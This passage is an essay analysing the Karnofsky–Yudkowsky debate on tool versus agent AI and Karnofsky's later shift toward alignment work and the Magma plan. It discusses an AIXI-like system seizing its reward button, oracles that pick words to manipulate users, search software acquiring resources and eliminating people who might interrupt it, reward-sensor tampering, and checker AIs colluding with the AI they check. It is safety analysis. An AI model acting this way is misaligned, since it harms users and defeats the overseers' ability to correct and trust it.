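where *g* is the cost of the route so far and *h* is an estimate of the cost still to come. If *h* is never too high, the first complete route that the program settles on is the best one. A faster version, weighted A\*, multiplies *h* by a number *w* greater than 1, and then guarantees only that the route costs at most *w* times as much as the best. With *w* = 1.5, a driver whose best route takes an hour may get one that takes 90 minutes. For a problem as open as "work out how to do X", Yudkowsky expected no guarantee of the single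 best answer. The plan that comes out depends partly on the user's scoring rule and partly on which plans the algorithm finds easy to invent, so someone who has checked only the scoring rule has not checked everything that determines the answer.

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how much a good planner needs. There is no perfect way to measure how many moves separate two positions of the cube. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and 15 more to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can do this with innate planning ability alone, so people studied the puzzle's structure and wrote programs that work quite differently from a brain. Karnofsky had pictured prediction as the human method on faster hardware. Yudkowsky replied that a planner able to improve on humanity's work on the cube would have to do original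 computer science and write its own code. Such a system might never modify itself, but it would still be much harder to inspect than a loop over a fixed list of actions.

Users may also be unable to check a tool's answer from its explanation. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can recommend a pawn move, but the true explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A planning oracle might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer. Nobody can confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted, so the user has to take the answer on faith.

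The cube is a poor example for this last point. Finding a 20-move solution is very hard, but anyone can check one by making the 20 moves. A laboratory can likewise make the protein and test it before any patient receives it. Neither check requires following the machine's reasoning, and Karnofsky had wanted people to rely on checks like these. They fail when the trial itself does the damage, or when the damage appears only years later or at full scale, as it might with a plan to reorganize a country's economy. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that even a careful owner could not safely use a tool for everything, but it does not show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent.

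### When the explanation becomes an action

Yudkowsky thought other things would go wrong even if plans had to be understandable, and he adapted an example from a LessWrong commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The oracle answers that he can't, that he will die soon and unavoidably, and that its report is 99.999% reliable. The patient then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

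The way the program fails depends on what it scores. If it scores the accuracy of the user's beliefs, a self-fulfilling prophecy counts as a success. If it scores how good the outcome is, it may tell the user something false because the falsehood leads him to do what the program rates highly. If it scores his happiness, it may try to persuade him to take drugs. In each case the user still makes the decision, but the program has selected its words for their effect on what he decides.

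Karnofsky's code, however, scores the plan and not the words. *Superintelligence 16*, a 2014 post for a LessWrong reading group, explains why this matters, using the example of a goal to produce paperclips. In an illustration with invented numbers, plan A would yield 1,000 paperclips but sounds so appalling that the user has a 1% chance of following it. Plan B would yield 900 and sounds pleasant, so he has a 90% chance of following that one.

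| What the program scores | Plan A | Plan B | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if he follows the plan | 1,000 | 900 | Plan A |
| Paperclips expected from telling him the plan | 10 | 810 | Plan B |

If a program scores plans by what they would achieve if followed, hiding what is appalling about plan A does not raise the plan's score. The user may still overlook it, but not because the scoring rewarded concealment.

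So the medical example works better as an objection to what Karnofsky's design would have to become, since it doesn't count against the design as he wrote it. A fixed display is enough for a route because a driver can read a map. For a plan with a million steps, the program must choose what to mention, and to choose well it has to predict what the user will understand. Yudkowsky suspected that people do this whenever they talk. The more the designers want good explanations, the closer they come to building a program that scores its words by their effect on the user. A crude display avoids this problem, but the user may then approve plans he doesn't understand.

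### Who should choose the design

Yudkowsky also argued that the Institute would be needed whichever design was best. Both an agent and a planning oracle must build a predictive model of the world and locate the user in it, so the two would be much more alike inside than they appear from outside. He compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks a specialist in optimizing sales for an orange company could not do the same for a banana company. An oracle that never modified itself would remove one dimension of the work, but he would still have hired nearly the same team.

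This reply defends the Institute but doesn't argue that tools are dangerous. If the Institute's expertise really was in judging AI designs of every kind, the reply answers Karnofsky's suggestion that a tool AGI would make earlier work on Friendliness pointless. But Karnofsky had been criticizing something narrower, a theory of safe goals for an agent. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had not made much progress in specifying how much people gain by requiring a human to approve an AI's suggestions. The dispute depends on the size of that gain, which neither man could measure in 2012.

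He was puzzled by Karnofsky's estimate of a 90% chance of disaster even after 100 of the best experts had checked the AI's goals. Human values are complicated, he wrote, but not infinitely so, and he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those people would miss something. He had never thought a proof would guarantee safety. He thought an AI *might* work if its designers proved that its goals would stay the same as it rewrote itself, but he considered doom certain without any proof. He agreed that most plausible-looking goals that designers could prove stable would also kill everyone, so the designers had to prove the right thing.

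Yudkowsky said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had 200 years to solve the problem with human-level intelligence and no penalty for guessing wrong. This is close to Karnofsky's reason for wanting a tool mode, which was that people could guess wrong and try again.

Karnofsky had complained that the Institute published almost nothing on the idea of AI as a tool. Yudkowsky answered that the idea was less obvious than it seemed to the person who had thought of it. It had not occurred to John McCarthy or Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, as the solution, and the leading textbook's three and a half pages on the risks of AI didn't mention it. This is a fair answer to the charge of negligence, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

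His other examples did more to undermine Karnofsky's claim that advice is the natural form for software to take. Most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate their memory, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that show them suggestions because those are the ones they look at. Karnofsky could still say that most software *could* run as a tool, but these examples show that designers remove the human whenever consulting him is more trouble than it is worth.

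### The exchange over AIXI

In the comments under the reply, Karnofsky tried to make the disagreement more precise. Yudkowsky had praised the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for specifying an AI so exactly that, after some discussion with the Institute's people, Hutter could see that it would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. That AI is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real computer could run in full. AIXI receives observations and rewards. It considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and gives each program *q* the weight

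2^(−ℓ(*q*)),

where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. A program 10 bits shorter than another therefore counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all these programs according to their weights.

Karnofsky supposed that somebody had found an efficient approximation to AIXI, and described how to use it as a tool:

1. The program computes the best policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. It prints the policy in a readable form and answers questions about its effects. It prints and answers by fixed procedures with no utility function of their own, and it contains no procedure for carrying the policy out.
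2. People examine the policy. If it looks destructive, they adjust the program, for example by changing the utility that it maximizes, until the policy looks safe.
3. They carry out the policy by some other means.
4. They repeat the process until they trust the program, and then consider automating more of it.

He claimed that this was better than developing a Friendliness theory before any AGI existed, because people could learn by experiment.

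Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not do the first step. Its reward depends on its own inputs, so it can be made to optimize any pattern in its sensor data but not a feature of the outside world. If the goal is a room full of healthy patients and the sensor is a camera, a photograph of healthy patients held in front of the lens would score just as well. AIXI also models the world as a weighted mixture of programs, some of which might describe atoms and others something no human has thought of, so the model may contain nothing that corresponds to a "patient". Its plans are only output signals. Yudkowsky said nobody knew how to give this type of AI a goal about the world itself, even in a toy universe.

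He had a further objection that applies to other designs too. People who ask what effect a plan will have mean the effects they care about. Suppose one of two plans for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection. If the AI's model of human values omits music, its report may leave that out. If its makers tell it to report every effect, the report will never end. So even a tool with no goals of its own needs a fairly good model of what matters to people. Karnofsky had hoped to avoid specifying human values, but the rule for what to report has to reflect them. A bad rule is less dangerous in a tool than in an agent because users can ask more questions or try the plan on a small scale, but they have to know that something is missing before they can ask about it.

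Karnofsky answered that he had used AIXI only because it was precise, and that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome such problems. His example was Google Maps, which works from limited inputs and does not think like a person, yet makes good predictions about the world. He couldn't learn anything from a dump of its calculations, but the route map lets him understand its predictions. Developers had found it easier, faster and safer to build such interfaces than to prove a program safe before running it, and he asked why the opposite should be true for AGI.

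Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with Google Maps. He had met many people who were each sure of a different analogy for AI, such as evolution, the industrial revolution or the steady improvement of computer chips, and he called arguing this way "reference class tennis". He said Google Maps was far simpler than a human brain. A better comparison might be the winner of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to improve film recommendations. That program blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would find it much harder to learn why it recommended a film than why Google Maps chose a route. He added that nobody gets an AI by extending a route-planner to more and more tasks.

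Karnofsky suspected that the prize-winners had good interfaces for understanding their program's choices and had used them to improve it. He asked for examples of existing software that had needed proof in advance. One reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code. Another pointed out that even a well-checked proof may leave out details such as how long a computer takes to run an encryption scheme, which an attacker can use to work out the key.

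Neither man cited the prize-winners' account, so the Netflix example doesn't settle their disagreement. Yudkowsky was right that we can infer little about a system from its resemblance to Google Maps if it is built differently inside. But his plan required people to understand parts of the AI while they were developing it. He expected this to account for perhaps 30% of the total difficulty, and thought his plans might fail because of it. The difficulty of reading an AI's reasoning therefore counts against the Institute's approach as well as Karnofsky's.

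### Muehlhauser and the seventh team

Luke Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (10 July 2012) answered the whole critique. He agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, and added difficulties of his own, such as an AI whose values change for the worse when it revises its picture of the world. He argued that Karnofsky's first objection, that an AGI believed to be Friendly would probably cause a disaster anyway, merely "punts" to the objection about tools, because the danger of the Institute's plan counts against it only if something safer is available. He thought Yudkowsky had shown that tools weren't much safer.

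He granted that Karnofsky had not made the common mistake of thinking everyone would be fine if people just built tools. Agents are powerful, so people have an incentive to build them. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. If each of seven teams independently has a 90% chance of sticking to tools, the chance that they all do is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

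This argument is about what people will build, not whether tools are safe. It also applies to Friendliness theory, since the seventh team can ignore a theory as easily as it can ignore a preference for tools. Muehlhauser thought the difference was that a Friendly AI, if it came first, could use its own intelligence to prevent every other catastrophe. He had little hope of a ban. He wrote in the comments that nuclear weapons require rare material that governments can track, while AI research requires a few computers, and an inspector could not easily recognize dangerous code. So the Institute was also relying on careless developers being restrained, and it expected a Friendly AI to restrain them.

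Karnofsky replied in the comments that summer, denying that his first objection depended on his second. The tool was one possible approach that he considered safer. If it turned out not to be, there might be other safer approaches that the Institute had not thought of, including some that only later progress on AI would make possible. He also said that the Institute could not escape his criticism by describing its mission more broadly. A group that offers to work out one specific theory is fairly easy to judge by its results, he argued, but if it offers to do whatever will reduce the risk from AI, donors have less to check and need stronger evidence that the team is exceptional. Muehlhauser did not change his mind. He wrote that the two sides seemed to be talking past each other, because his idea of Friendly AI work included comparing possible approaches.

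After this answer, Karnofsky's case no longer depended on the Google Maps design. His remaining objection was to committing to a theory before anyone could test it. It is harder to refute, since nobody can show that no safer approach exists, but it is less useful as advice. It gives people a reason to wait for better tools but offers no guidance on what to do if the seventh team doesn't wait.

### Bostrom on powerful search

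Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, discussed tool AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) quotes the main passages at length. Bostrom begins with a programmer who specifies only a formal test of success and leaves the software to find something that passes it. If the problem is hard, the software has to plan which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. While looking for a plan likely to find a solution in time, it may come up with one that begins by acquiring more computers and eliminating people who might interrupt the search. The software would then have produced the sort of plan that people fear from an agent, even though no one gave it a goal in the world.

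The argument has a gap between finding such a plan and carrying it out. Bostrom describes a catastrophe that happens once the software carries out the plan, but Karnofsky's tool was supposed to have only a short list of safe actions. If those limits hold, the software can't carry out the plan. But the limits then have to hold against the machine's own intelligence, which makes the tool the confined agent that Karnofsky said it wasn't. Bostrom's argument therefore weakens the claim that a tool doesn't need to be confined, but it doesn't show that every tool would escape confinement.

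Several members of the reading group thought the danger depended on the type of search. One wrote that he could pause an ordinary constraint-solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions, and predict exactly what it would do next. He expected hidden agents only in opaque methods, such as neural networks. *Superintelligence 16* also questions whether every powerful tool has to search for plans. Someone could tell a machine what they intend to do, and it could describe the main consequences, selecting its answers for their accuracy, not their effect on the world. This is probably the safest version of a tool, but people would have to come up with the plans, and much of the appeal of Karnofsky's design was that it would do this for them.

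Bostrom concluded that if agent-like behaviour may arise by accident, it would be better to build an agent deliberately, so that its programmers can more easily see which criteria determine what it does. That follows only if they can write those criteria well. If they can't, an accidental agent with few powers may be less dangerous than a powerful one built deliberately.

In a July 2014 LessWrong post, *Tools want to become agents*, Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong made a simpler argument. He imagined someone asking a tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else its owner has, so the best plan could be to let the AI act. Tallinn had worried that impatient people would connect the tool to a program that carries out its advice. In Armstrong's case, the tool itself recommends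 this, though it has no desires and isn't deceiving anyone. The owner can refuse, so the tool has not become unsafe on its own, but refusing means rejecting the plan with the highest score.

### Agents as better products

Gwern, an independent writer, gave the fullest argument that tools will lose out to agents. It starts from what people want to buy. A driver wants to reach his destination without having to drive, rather than get good advice about a route.

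A human in the loop also becomes more expensive as the machine improves. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction *p* of the time belongs to the machine and the machine becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. If human review takes half the time, an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. Suppose instead that a job takes 100 minutes, of which a person spends 10 reviewing the result:

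| Machine's speed | Total time | Share taken by the human |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 100 minutes | 10% |
| 10 times as fast | 19 minutes | 53% |
| 100 times as fast | 10.9 minutes | 92% |

The human works as fast as before but now accounts for nearly all the delay. He may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse.

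The chess example makes the case look stronger than it is elsewhere, because chess has a clear winner and a bad move hurts nobody. Where a rare error would do great harm, an owner may keep a slow reviewer as insurance. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. So his economic argument shows that a preference for tools is unlikely to last by itself, but not that a rule backed by penalties would fail.

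His YouTube example connects the economics to safety. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The lead author said in 2019 that this was the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because the new system accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. A recommender looks like a tool because it only displays suggestions, but this one chooses them for what they lead the viewer to do, as the oracle did in Yudkowsky's medical example. The earlier system used Karnofsky's safe way of scoring, and YouTube made more progress by abandoning it.

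Gwern suspects that Google Maps is also no longer just a tool. Google presumably tests variations on its users and keeps those that increase user traffic and advertising revenue. Drivers follow the routes, which changes road traffic, and the new data feeds back into the system. He calls the result a "secret agent". He offers no evidence that Google picks routes for revenue, and a company seeking profit can run a program that looks only for the fastest route. Still, Karnofsky chose this example for its transparency, and a user who sees only the map cannot tell what the whole system is optimizing.

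### Agents as better learners

Gwern's more original claim is that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful, because a system that can choose what to look at learns faster. Suppose a machine must find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε examples to locate the point within ε. If it can choose each example, it can test the midpoint, discard half the line and repeat, which takes about log₂(1/ε) examples. For ε = 0.001, that is 10 examples instead of roughly 1,000.

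His main example from practice is the Go program AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength. Learning by playing also exposes a program to strategies so bad that no human in the collection tried them. A program that has only studied good human games may be helpless against such strategies.

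Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except report, so every tool is also a possible agent, and the best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any subset. He notes that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares only performance, not the likelihood of harm, so a buyer who cares about both may reasonably choose a tool.

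A bigger problem is that Gwern uses "action" too broadly. His list includes a network choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing and which examples to train on. None of these takes a decision away from a person. Karnofsky objected to machines that carry out plans in the world without review, and a system could do all of this and still only report its conclusions. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only on a simulated board. When it played Lee Sedol in 2016, a human read its moves from a screen and placed the stones.

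That is only a partial defense of tool AI, because AlphaGo was trained to win. A more general system trained this way might acquire goals of its own, and showing its answers on a screen would not remove them. It would then be an agent in a box, and Yudkowsky's older arguments against boxing an agent would apply. So the learning argument leaves Karnofsky's distinction between reporting and executing intact, but it weakens his assurance that a system limited to reporting has no reason to deceive.

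Some people doubted that advanced AI would take the form of general agents. K. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that it would come as many separate services. *Book Review* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates his view with Google Translate and AlphaGo: nobody had a reason to write one program that both translated languages and played Go. Such services would turn inputs into outputs without the goals that a general agent needs to operate independently, and so would be safer. But a narrow program isn't necessarily a tool, since a trading program can be very narrow and still act without human approval. The example is also less convincing now that single language models translate, write code and answer medical questions.

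Yudkowsky's side has since restated both claims in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The page says that engineers can't make an AI come out as a docile tool just by wishing it, and that companies are trying to build agents anyway because customers want them. The business motive is easy to observe, but sales of agents are no evidence either way on the technical question of whether training makes an AI more driven against its makers' wishes.

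In late 2021 Gwern wrote on LessWrong that his rebuttal still basically stood. He took military drones as confirmation, because the Pentagon had moved away from promising that a human would authorize every action. But he said he would now put more emphasis on how hard it had turned out to be to separate tools from agents. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict text, yet it could imitate agents. Agency now seemed to him to appear by default in any interesting system and to be hard to keep out.

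This weakens Karnofsky's challenge to the Institute, in which he assumed that an AI's makers could replace an instruction to act with an instruction to report. GPT-3's makers had written neither a goal nor a separate instruction to act. A network that predicts the text of a report can also predict the text of a command, and whether the command does anything depends on what somebody has connected to the output. The owner can still leave the output unconnected, but nothing in the network's code requires it.

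## Karnofsky's change of mind, 2016 to 2022

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced on 6 September that he had turned from a skeptic of work on the risks of advanced AI into an advocate of it. The same day MIRI (2016), as the Singularity Institute now called itself, announced a $500,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, where he was executive director. He now accepted the Institute's view of the problem of how to give a powerful AI goals that match what people want, by then usually called the value alignment problem. But he still doubted the Institute's solution, and he had not entirely given up on the tool AI he had argued for in 2012.

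### The missing rebuttal

Karnofsky explained his reasons in a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. When he first heard about the risk in 2007, he could see the basic logic but felt unqualified to judge it, so he looked at who else believed it and found few people with relevant expertise. He assumed that a subject this important must have real experts, and that if they ignored the Institute, they probably had a strong argument against it that they weren't bothering to make.

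In 2011 he thought he had found that argument. None of the Institute's supporters he spoke to had a good explanation of why future AIs would be agents, while friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool intuitive. So his best guess was that the experts knew about the tool-agent distinction and the Institute had missed it. That guess, which could be wrong even if tools were as safe as he believed, was the first thing he gave up.

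Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. By June 2014, after a few months of investigation, he suspected that nobody was acting even though action might help.

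Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it a clearer statement of what the Institute had been saying for years without much success, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favorable attention. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the field's leading textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing and saw no AI researcher making an argument like his own about tool AI.

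Bayes's rule shows why this affected him more than the earlier silence. Let C be the hypothesis that the experts had a strong counterargument, and N the hypothesis that they had never looked into the matter. After some evidence E,

P(C | E) / P(N | E) = P(C) / P(N) × P(E | C) / P(E | N).

Silence is about equally likely under C and N, so it is weak evidence for either. The reception of a famous book is a better test, because the book gives the experts a reason to speak. Suppose Karnofsky was 80% sure of C, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the chance of no good rebuttal appearing was 20% under C and 90% under N. When none appeared, the odds would fall to 4 × 0.2/0.9, or about 0.89 to 1, and his confidence in C to 47%. These numbers are invented, but they show how one surprising reception could greatly weaken a belief that years of silence had barely changed.

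Karnofsky considered a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 another major reason he changed his mind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, organized it. The open letter that followed, together with reports he had from the conference, convinced him that his guess about a hidden counterargument was wrong, though he thought the letter was too broadly worded to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks from AI than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

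"Refuted" may be too strong, because people who attend a conference on AI risk are more likely than their colleagues to take it seriously. In another 2016 post, which made AI risk a priority, Karnofsky reported that his team had requested 35 conversations with AI researchers, seeking out skeptics in particular, and had held 25. They met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers whom they thought might be highly skeptical had declined to talk. Most of those who did talk hadn't spent much time on the question. That supports his view that the field had not engaged with it, but the researchers who declined could still have had a good counterargument.

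### What he then said about tools

Researchers did not use the tool argument, but this is weak evidence against tools. It shows that the argument wasn't the reason for their lack of interest, and they may never have considered it. Karnofsky had better evidence in how people were now building AI, although he listed it among the lesser reasons for his change of mind.

Karnofsky had guessed that people could generally see how a program reached its results, and that tools would not be harder to build than agents. By 2016, much of the excitement in AI was about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and reinforcement learning. He wrote that both seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reached its results, and that reinforcement learning might also make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool.

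The difference from his Google Maps design is easy to see. Reinforcement learning produces a policy π, which takes the current situation *s* and returns an action π(*s*). Training adjusts the policy to increase

E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …],

the expected total of the rewards to come. A trained policy can return an action without any of the forecasts and scores that the Google Maps design could have shown its user. The policy's owner can still print the action instead of carrying it out, but has to build the explanation separately.

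Karnofsky had acknowledged both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. By 2016 he saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he didn't dismiss it entirely. He therefore conceded much of what critics had said about how hard tools would be to build, but not that a working tool would be as dangerous as an agent. Neither 2016 text addresses Yudkowsky's arguments for that claim.

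Karnofsky had also become more cautious about testing. In 2012 he had wanted people to give an AI more autonomy as it proved reliable in one area after another. In the 2016 post on priorities, he described a case where this could fail. The AI company DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari video games, with the game score as its reward. A much more capable system, not confined to a game, might learn to get the highest possible reward by altering the sensor that reports the score and then preventing anyone from changing it back. It might learn this only after it had become sophisticated and had a lot of data about the real world, so it could look safe in every earlier test.

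The Institute had warned of an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its makers. In this example, the early good behaviour is genuine, because the system has not yet found the harmful strategy. An operator who removes one layer of review after each success could therefore be misled even though the system has not deceived anyone. Step-by-step trials can still be useful, but the people running them have to ask whether the next step gives the system options it lacked in the last test.

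### Acting without feedback

Karnofsky's remaining objection in 2012 was to relying on a theory that nobody could test. By his own account, he had once believed that good ideas came almost entirely from feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust, and from competition that rewards what works. He helped found GiveWell partly because he thought most charities lacked both.

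Reading about history weakened this belief. A scan of 100 claimed successes in philanthropy turned up more impressive cases than he expected, and many had gone roughly as planned without much feedback. He also pointed to Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the US defense research agency DARPA, which had produced great value from long-term bets while facing little competition. His main example among thinkers was Jeremy Bentham, who used simple principles to argue for positions that many of his contemporaries found repugnant, including abolishing slavery and decriminalizing homosexual acts.

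These examples support a modest conclusion. Karnofsky considered whether he was seeing only the successes, and answered that many of the philanthropic ones came from a few very large foundations, not from lucky winners in an enormous field. That is reasonable for foundations but less so for thinkers, because those whose conclusions nobody now shares are harder to find. Bentham was also arguing about how people should behave, and success at that isn't much evidence of an ability to predict what an unbuilt machine will do.

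Karnofsky still thought that feedback loops were powerful and that many effective altruists (people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible) gave them too little weight. He also still thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it was logical and had no obvious flaw. But he would now investigate such an idea seriously, and might act on it if it held up.

Karnofsky also partly withdrew the comparison to designing Facebook before the Internet. He wrote that he had once put significant weight on the argument that early safety work would probably be irrelevant because AI would change so much. He said he had moved away from it because transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and because he had learned of technical problems worth working on whenever it arrived.

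Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI was much the same as Tallinn's 2011 estimate for AGI, which had not persuaded him at the time. The two terms aren't identical, and Karnofsky said his views on timing had changed significantly during 2015. Still, the number alone can't explain his change of mind. He seems to have become more willing to act on a 10% chance because he now saw something useful to do about it.

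### A priority and a grant with reservations

When Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority in 2016, he committed senior staff time more than money, because he knew of few projects ready for funding. He planned to review the decision in about a year. In 2012 he had questioned whether anyone needed to build agents at all. Much of the technical work he now wanted concerned how to make them behave, such as designing a learning system that does not seize control of its own reward, or one that avoids actions with unreasonably far-reaching effects.

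Karnofsky was not yet calling for laws to restrain developers. He thought regulating AI at that time would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, because existing systems did a lot of good and posed few risks, and rules might drive research underground or abroad. He did want institutions to study when governments should intervene, and to look for signs that particular scenarios were becoming more likely.

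MIRI was an obvious candidate for a grant but difficult to assess. Open Philanthropy asked it for five of its best recent results, all from its "agent foundations" program, which used mathematics to study how a highly reliable agent would have to reason. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove. The fifth concerned how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

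The review was thorough for a grant of this size. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, shared the detailed reviews of the first four results, and eight outside academics also contributed. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research program. Karnofsky, his colleagues and the advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

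Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one said few computer scientists could have achieved what Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar did in one paper. The advisers compared the output to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. The strong consensus was that MIRI's mathematical program was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning had also made Karnofsky less confident in tool AI.

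MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would need much more discussion than they had time for. If so, their low opinion is weak evidence about the progress. But MIRI could have made the same argument if it had achieved nothing, and a donor can't act on it. Open Philanthropy accepted part of the point by calling its own assessment uncertain, and noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about the work.

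Open Philanthropy therefore rejected a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. The staff thought they could have justified any annual figure from nothing to $1.5 million, and chose one that would signal their attitude. They credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when almost nobody else did, and with drawing people into the field. They also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

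These reservations continue the 2012 critique more than they reverse it. Karnofsky had objected then to a small group working on an abstract theory with little outside evidence of success, and in 2016 his organization paid reviewers to look for such evidence and found little. He had changed his judgment of the problem, and therefore of the value of having unusual people work on it. Social pressure may have played a part, since Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, the grant's main investigator, but he considered his changing social circle a relatively minor influence. The published criticism also makes it hard to see the grant as a simple favor to friends.

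Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, dates the 2016 award to August in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. Open Philanthropy renewed and increased the award in October 2017. It made another in February 2019, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

| Award | Amount | Period | Average per year |
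|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |

### The 2022 plan for a careful company

In August 2022 Karnofsky published an essay on how a company might align transformative AI if it was about to build it. He called this kind of exercise "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that the key events happen in a world much like the present one. His imaginary company, Magma, expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years to take precautions before there is much chance that somebody else will deploy such a system.

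Magma would use a method that Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra called human feedback on diverse tasks. An AI attempts many kinds of work, people judge the results, and training makes the behaviour they like more common. People can reward only what looks good to them, so if an AI gets a better rating by hiding a mistake, training teaches it to hide mistakes.

Karnofsky's answer was to combine several measures, none of which he expected to be enough alone:

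- Magma trains its AIs to be honest and to accept correction, and includes unusual and deliberately difficult situations in the training.
- It limits what some AIs can do, for example by giving them narrow abilities or training them to care only about short-term results, while keeping them useful for tasks such as safety research.
- It uses AIs to criticize and supervise one another.
- It looks for security holes, and for ways an AI could manipulate the staff, and closes them before a badly behaved AI can exploit them.
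- It keeps testing whether all this is working. If it finds a serious threat, it uses the evidence to argue for slowing AI development across the industry.

Each measure can make another work better. If a second AI points out the hidden mistake, the human judge can give the first AI a low rating, and training no longer rewards concealment. Limits on an AI's abilities can make a test more informative. Suppose there is a 30% chance that training has produced an AI with bad goals, and that a well-behaved AI passes a safety test 99% of the time. If a bad AI can recognize the test and passes it 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of bad goals only to 28%. If a bad AI is too limited to recognize the test and passes just 20% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to 8%. But Magma can't assume that the result carries over to a more capable system.

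Using AIs to check other AIs works less well if the checkers make the same mistakes. If three checkers each miss 30% of deceptions and their errors are independent, all three miss only 2.7% (0.3³). But three copies of the same model may all miss the same deceptions, which would leave the figure at 30%. They might also cooperate with the AI they are supposed to check. Magma therefore needs checkers that fail in different ways, and it may not know whether it has them.

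That December, Karnofsky presented his hopes to a wider audience in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He used Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who has to choose an adult to run a company when some of the candidates are manipulative. He hoped for limited AI, for AIs that check one another, and for "digital neuroscience", which would let people read an AI's aims from its workings instead of inferring them from its behaviour, and perhaps change them. In 2012 he had assumed that software would usually allow this sort of inspection, but by 2022 he was hoping that researchers would find a way to do it.

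### Whether he had given up restraint

By 2022 Karnofsky had moved toward alignment but had not abandoned restraint. He had lost confidence that people could simply build tools, he was funding research on how to make agents behave, and in 2016 he opposed regulation for the time being. But he has Magma limit its AIs' abilities and close security holes, which would be of little use if he trusted training to produce good goals. These measures are restraints because they are supposed to work when the training has failed. AIs that check one another can serve as both alignment and restraint, since they improve the goals during training and restrain a bad AI during use.

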